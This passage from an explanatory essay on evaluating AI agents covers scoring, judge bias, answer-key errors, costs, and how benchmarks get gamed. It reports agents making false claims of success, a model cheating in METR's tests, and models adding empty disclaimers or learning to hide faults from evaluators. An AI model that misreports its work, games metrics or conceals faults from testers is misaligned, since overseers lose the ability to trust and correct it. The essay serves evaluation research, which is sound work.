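Agent A can still be the right choice if checking takes little effort. Suppose the company checks every claim of success and catches every false one, and each check takes v points off the agent's score. A claims success 94 times and now scores 110 − 94v, while B claims it 70 times and scores 92 − 70v. A scores higher if each check takes off less than 0.75 points, which is realistic for a team with a fast and thorough test suite. It is less realistic when an expert has to read a long report to check each claim.

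Because users value these outcomes differently, an evaluator should publish separate counts of successes, disclosed failures and undisclosed failures, and let readers apply their own weights. Counting undisclosed failures requires comparing each of the agent's reports with its trajectory. A program can do part of this, but someone has to write the checks for each type of task, and a judge still has to assess the vaguer claims.

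### Check the judge and the answer key

A judge model's errors can hide a real difference between models or create a false one. Suppose the judge catches 90% of misleading reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 40% of one model's reports are misleading and 10% of another's are, the judge will flag 42% and 18%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 24. If the judge instead wrongly flags 20% of the second model's honest reports because of their style, that model's figure rises to 27% and the gap shrinks to 15 points, half its true size.

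Overall agreement with human labels wouldn't reveal that bias, so the evaluator needs human labels for each model being tested. If a person takes five minutes per report, labeling 200 reports takes about 17 hours, or 50 if three people label each one. Reducing the number of questions that need a judge usually takes less work.

The judge model should come from outside the tested families. In the Princeton study, GPT-4o judged safety and wrote the paraphrases, while GPT-4o mini was one of the models tested. When a test covers all the leading families, every strong judge may belong to a tested family. The evaluator can then use two judges from different families, publish both sets of results and treat any ranking that depends on the choice of judge as unsettled.

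Mistakes in the answer key also distort measures of behaviour. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that solves a task correctly and is confident in its answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost all the agents, and calibration improved most.

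### Fit the design to the budget

Testing five models on 100 tasks, with two wordings, two harnesses and five runs of each combination, takes 10,000 runs and costs $18,400 at $1.84 per run. A smaller design could spread the wordings across the five runs and use the second harness on only 30 of the tasks, which would take 3,250 runs and cost about $6,000. The smaller design measures the effect of the harness less precisely but would still detect a large reversal.

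These prices are probably too low for long tasks and newer models. In Li and colleagues' tests, some pairings of model and harness cost around $20 per task. An evaluator who can afford only one run of each task can still record the trajectories, state which setup was used, include some impossible tasks, and compare what the agent reports with the record of what it did.

How much evaluation an agent needs should depend on how it will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before they take effect, while an unattended customer-service agent acts without that review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in unattended customer service.

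### Objections to measuring behaviour

Grading an agent's trajectory may penalise valid methods. *AgentLens* (2026) looks for "lucky passes", where a coding agent's work passes the tests despite a poor process. Part of its score depends on how closely a run follows known good solutions, so an agent that finds a new and better method could lose points. None of the separate signals in *AgentLens* reliably distinguished passing runs from failing ones, but their combination did.

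The objection is a good reason not to grade an agent on whether it read files before editing them or ran tests in a particular order. It is a much weaker reason not to check whether the agent broke a stated limit or made a false claim about its work, since those are faults whatever method it used. Evaluators can still describe the agent's other habits without grading them. Rabanser and colleagues likewise let users leave similarity of steps out of the consistency score, because trying different approaches can be useful.

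Giving every model the same prompt may favour one of them, but tuning the prompt for each model may hide the habits that the evaluator wants to measure. For example, if the prompt tuned for Claude Opus 5 includes an instruction not to check its work twice, the results won't show that it double-checks by default.

Evaluators should test each model with both a short, plain prompt and a tuned prompt, and label the results accordingly. Results with the plain prompt show what someone who uses the model without adjusting it will get. Results with the tuned prompt show what a developer can achieve, provided that each model gets the same tuning effort and the tuning uses tasks outside the evaluation. The difference between the two shows how easily a model's habits change. Testing both doubles the number of runs, so an evaluator with a small budget should choose the prompt that matches how the reader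 will use the model.

Published measures may also become training targets. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. For instance, if a benchmark gives credit for disclosure, a model could learn to end every report with "some items may be incomplete". This would raise its score without helping users tell which reports to check.

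Evaluations are harder to game when they pair measures. For example, an evaluator can give credit only for disclosures that name the actual gap, and count false warnings against the agent. Evaluators can also measure both calibration and discrimination, because a model that gives the same confidence on every task can score well on calibration but not on discrimination. New or private tasks also help because a model can't learn their answers in advance, but these tasks are expensive to write, and outsiders can't inspect the private ones.

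Training a model to do well on a measure can benefit users, for example if its reports come to match its trajectories on unfamiliar tasks. But the model may instead learn to hide its faults from the test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fairly easy to see, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think outside tests before release can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
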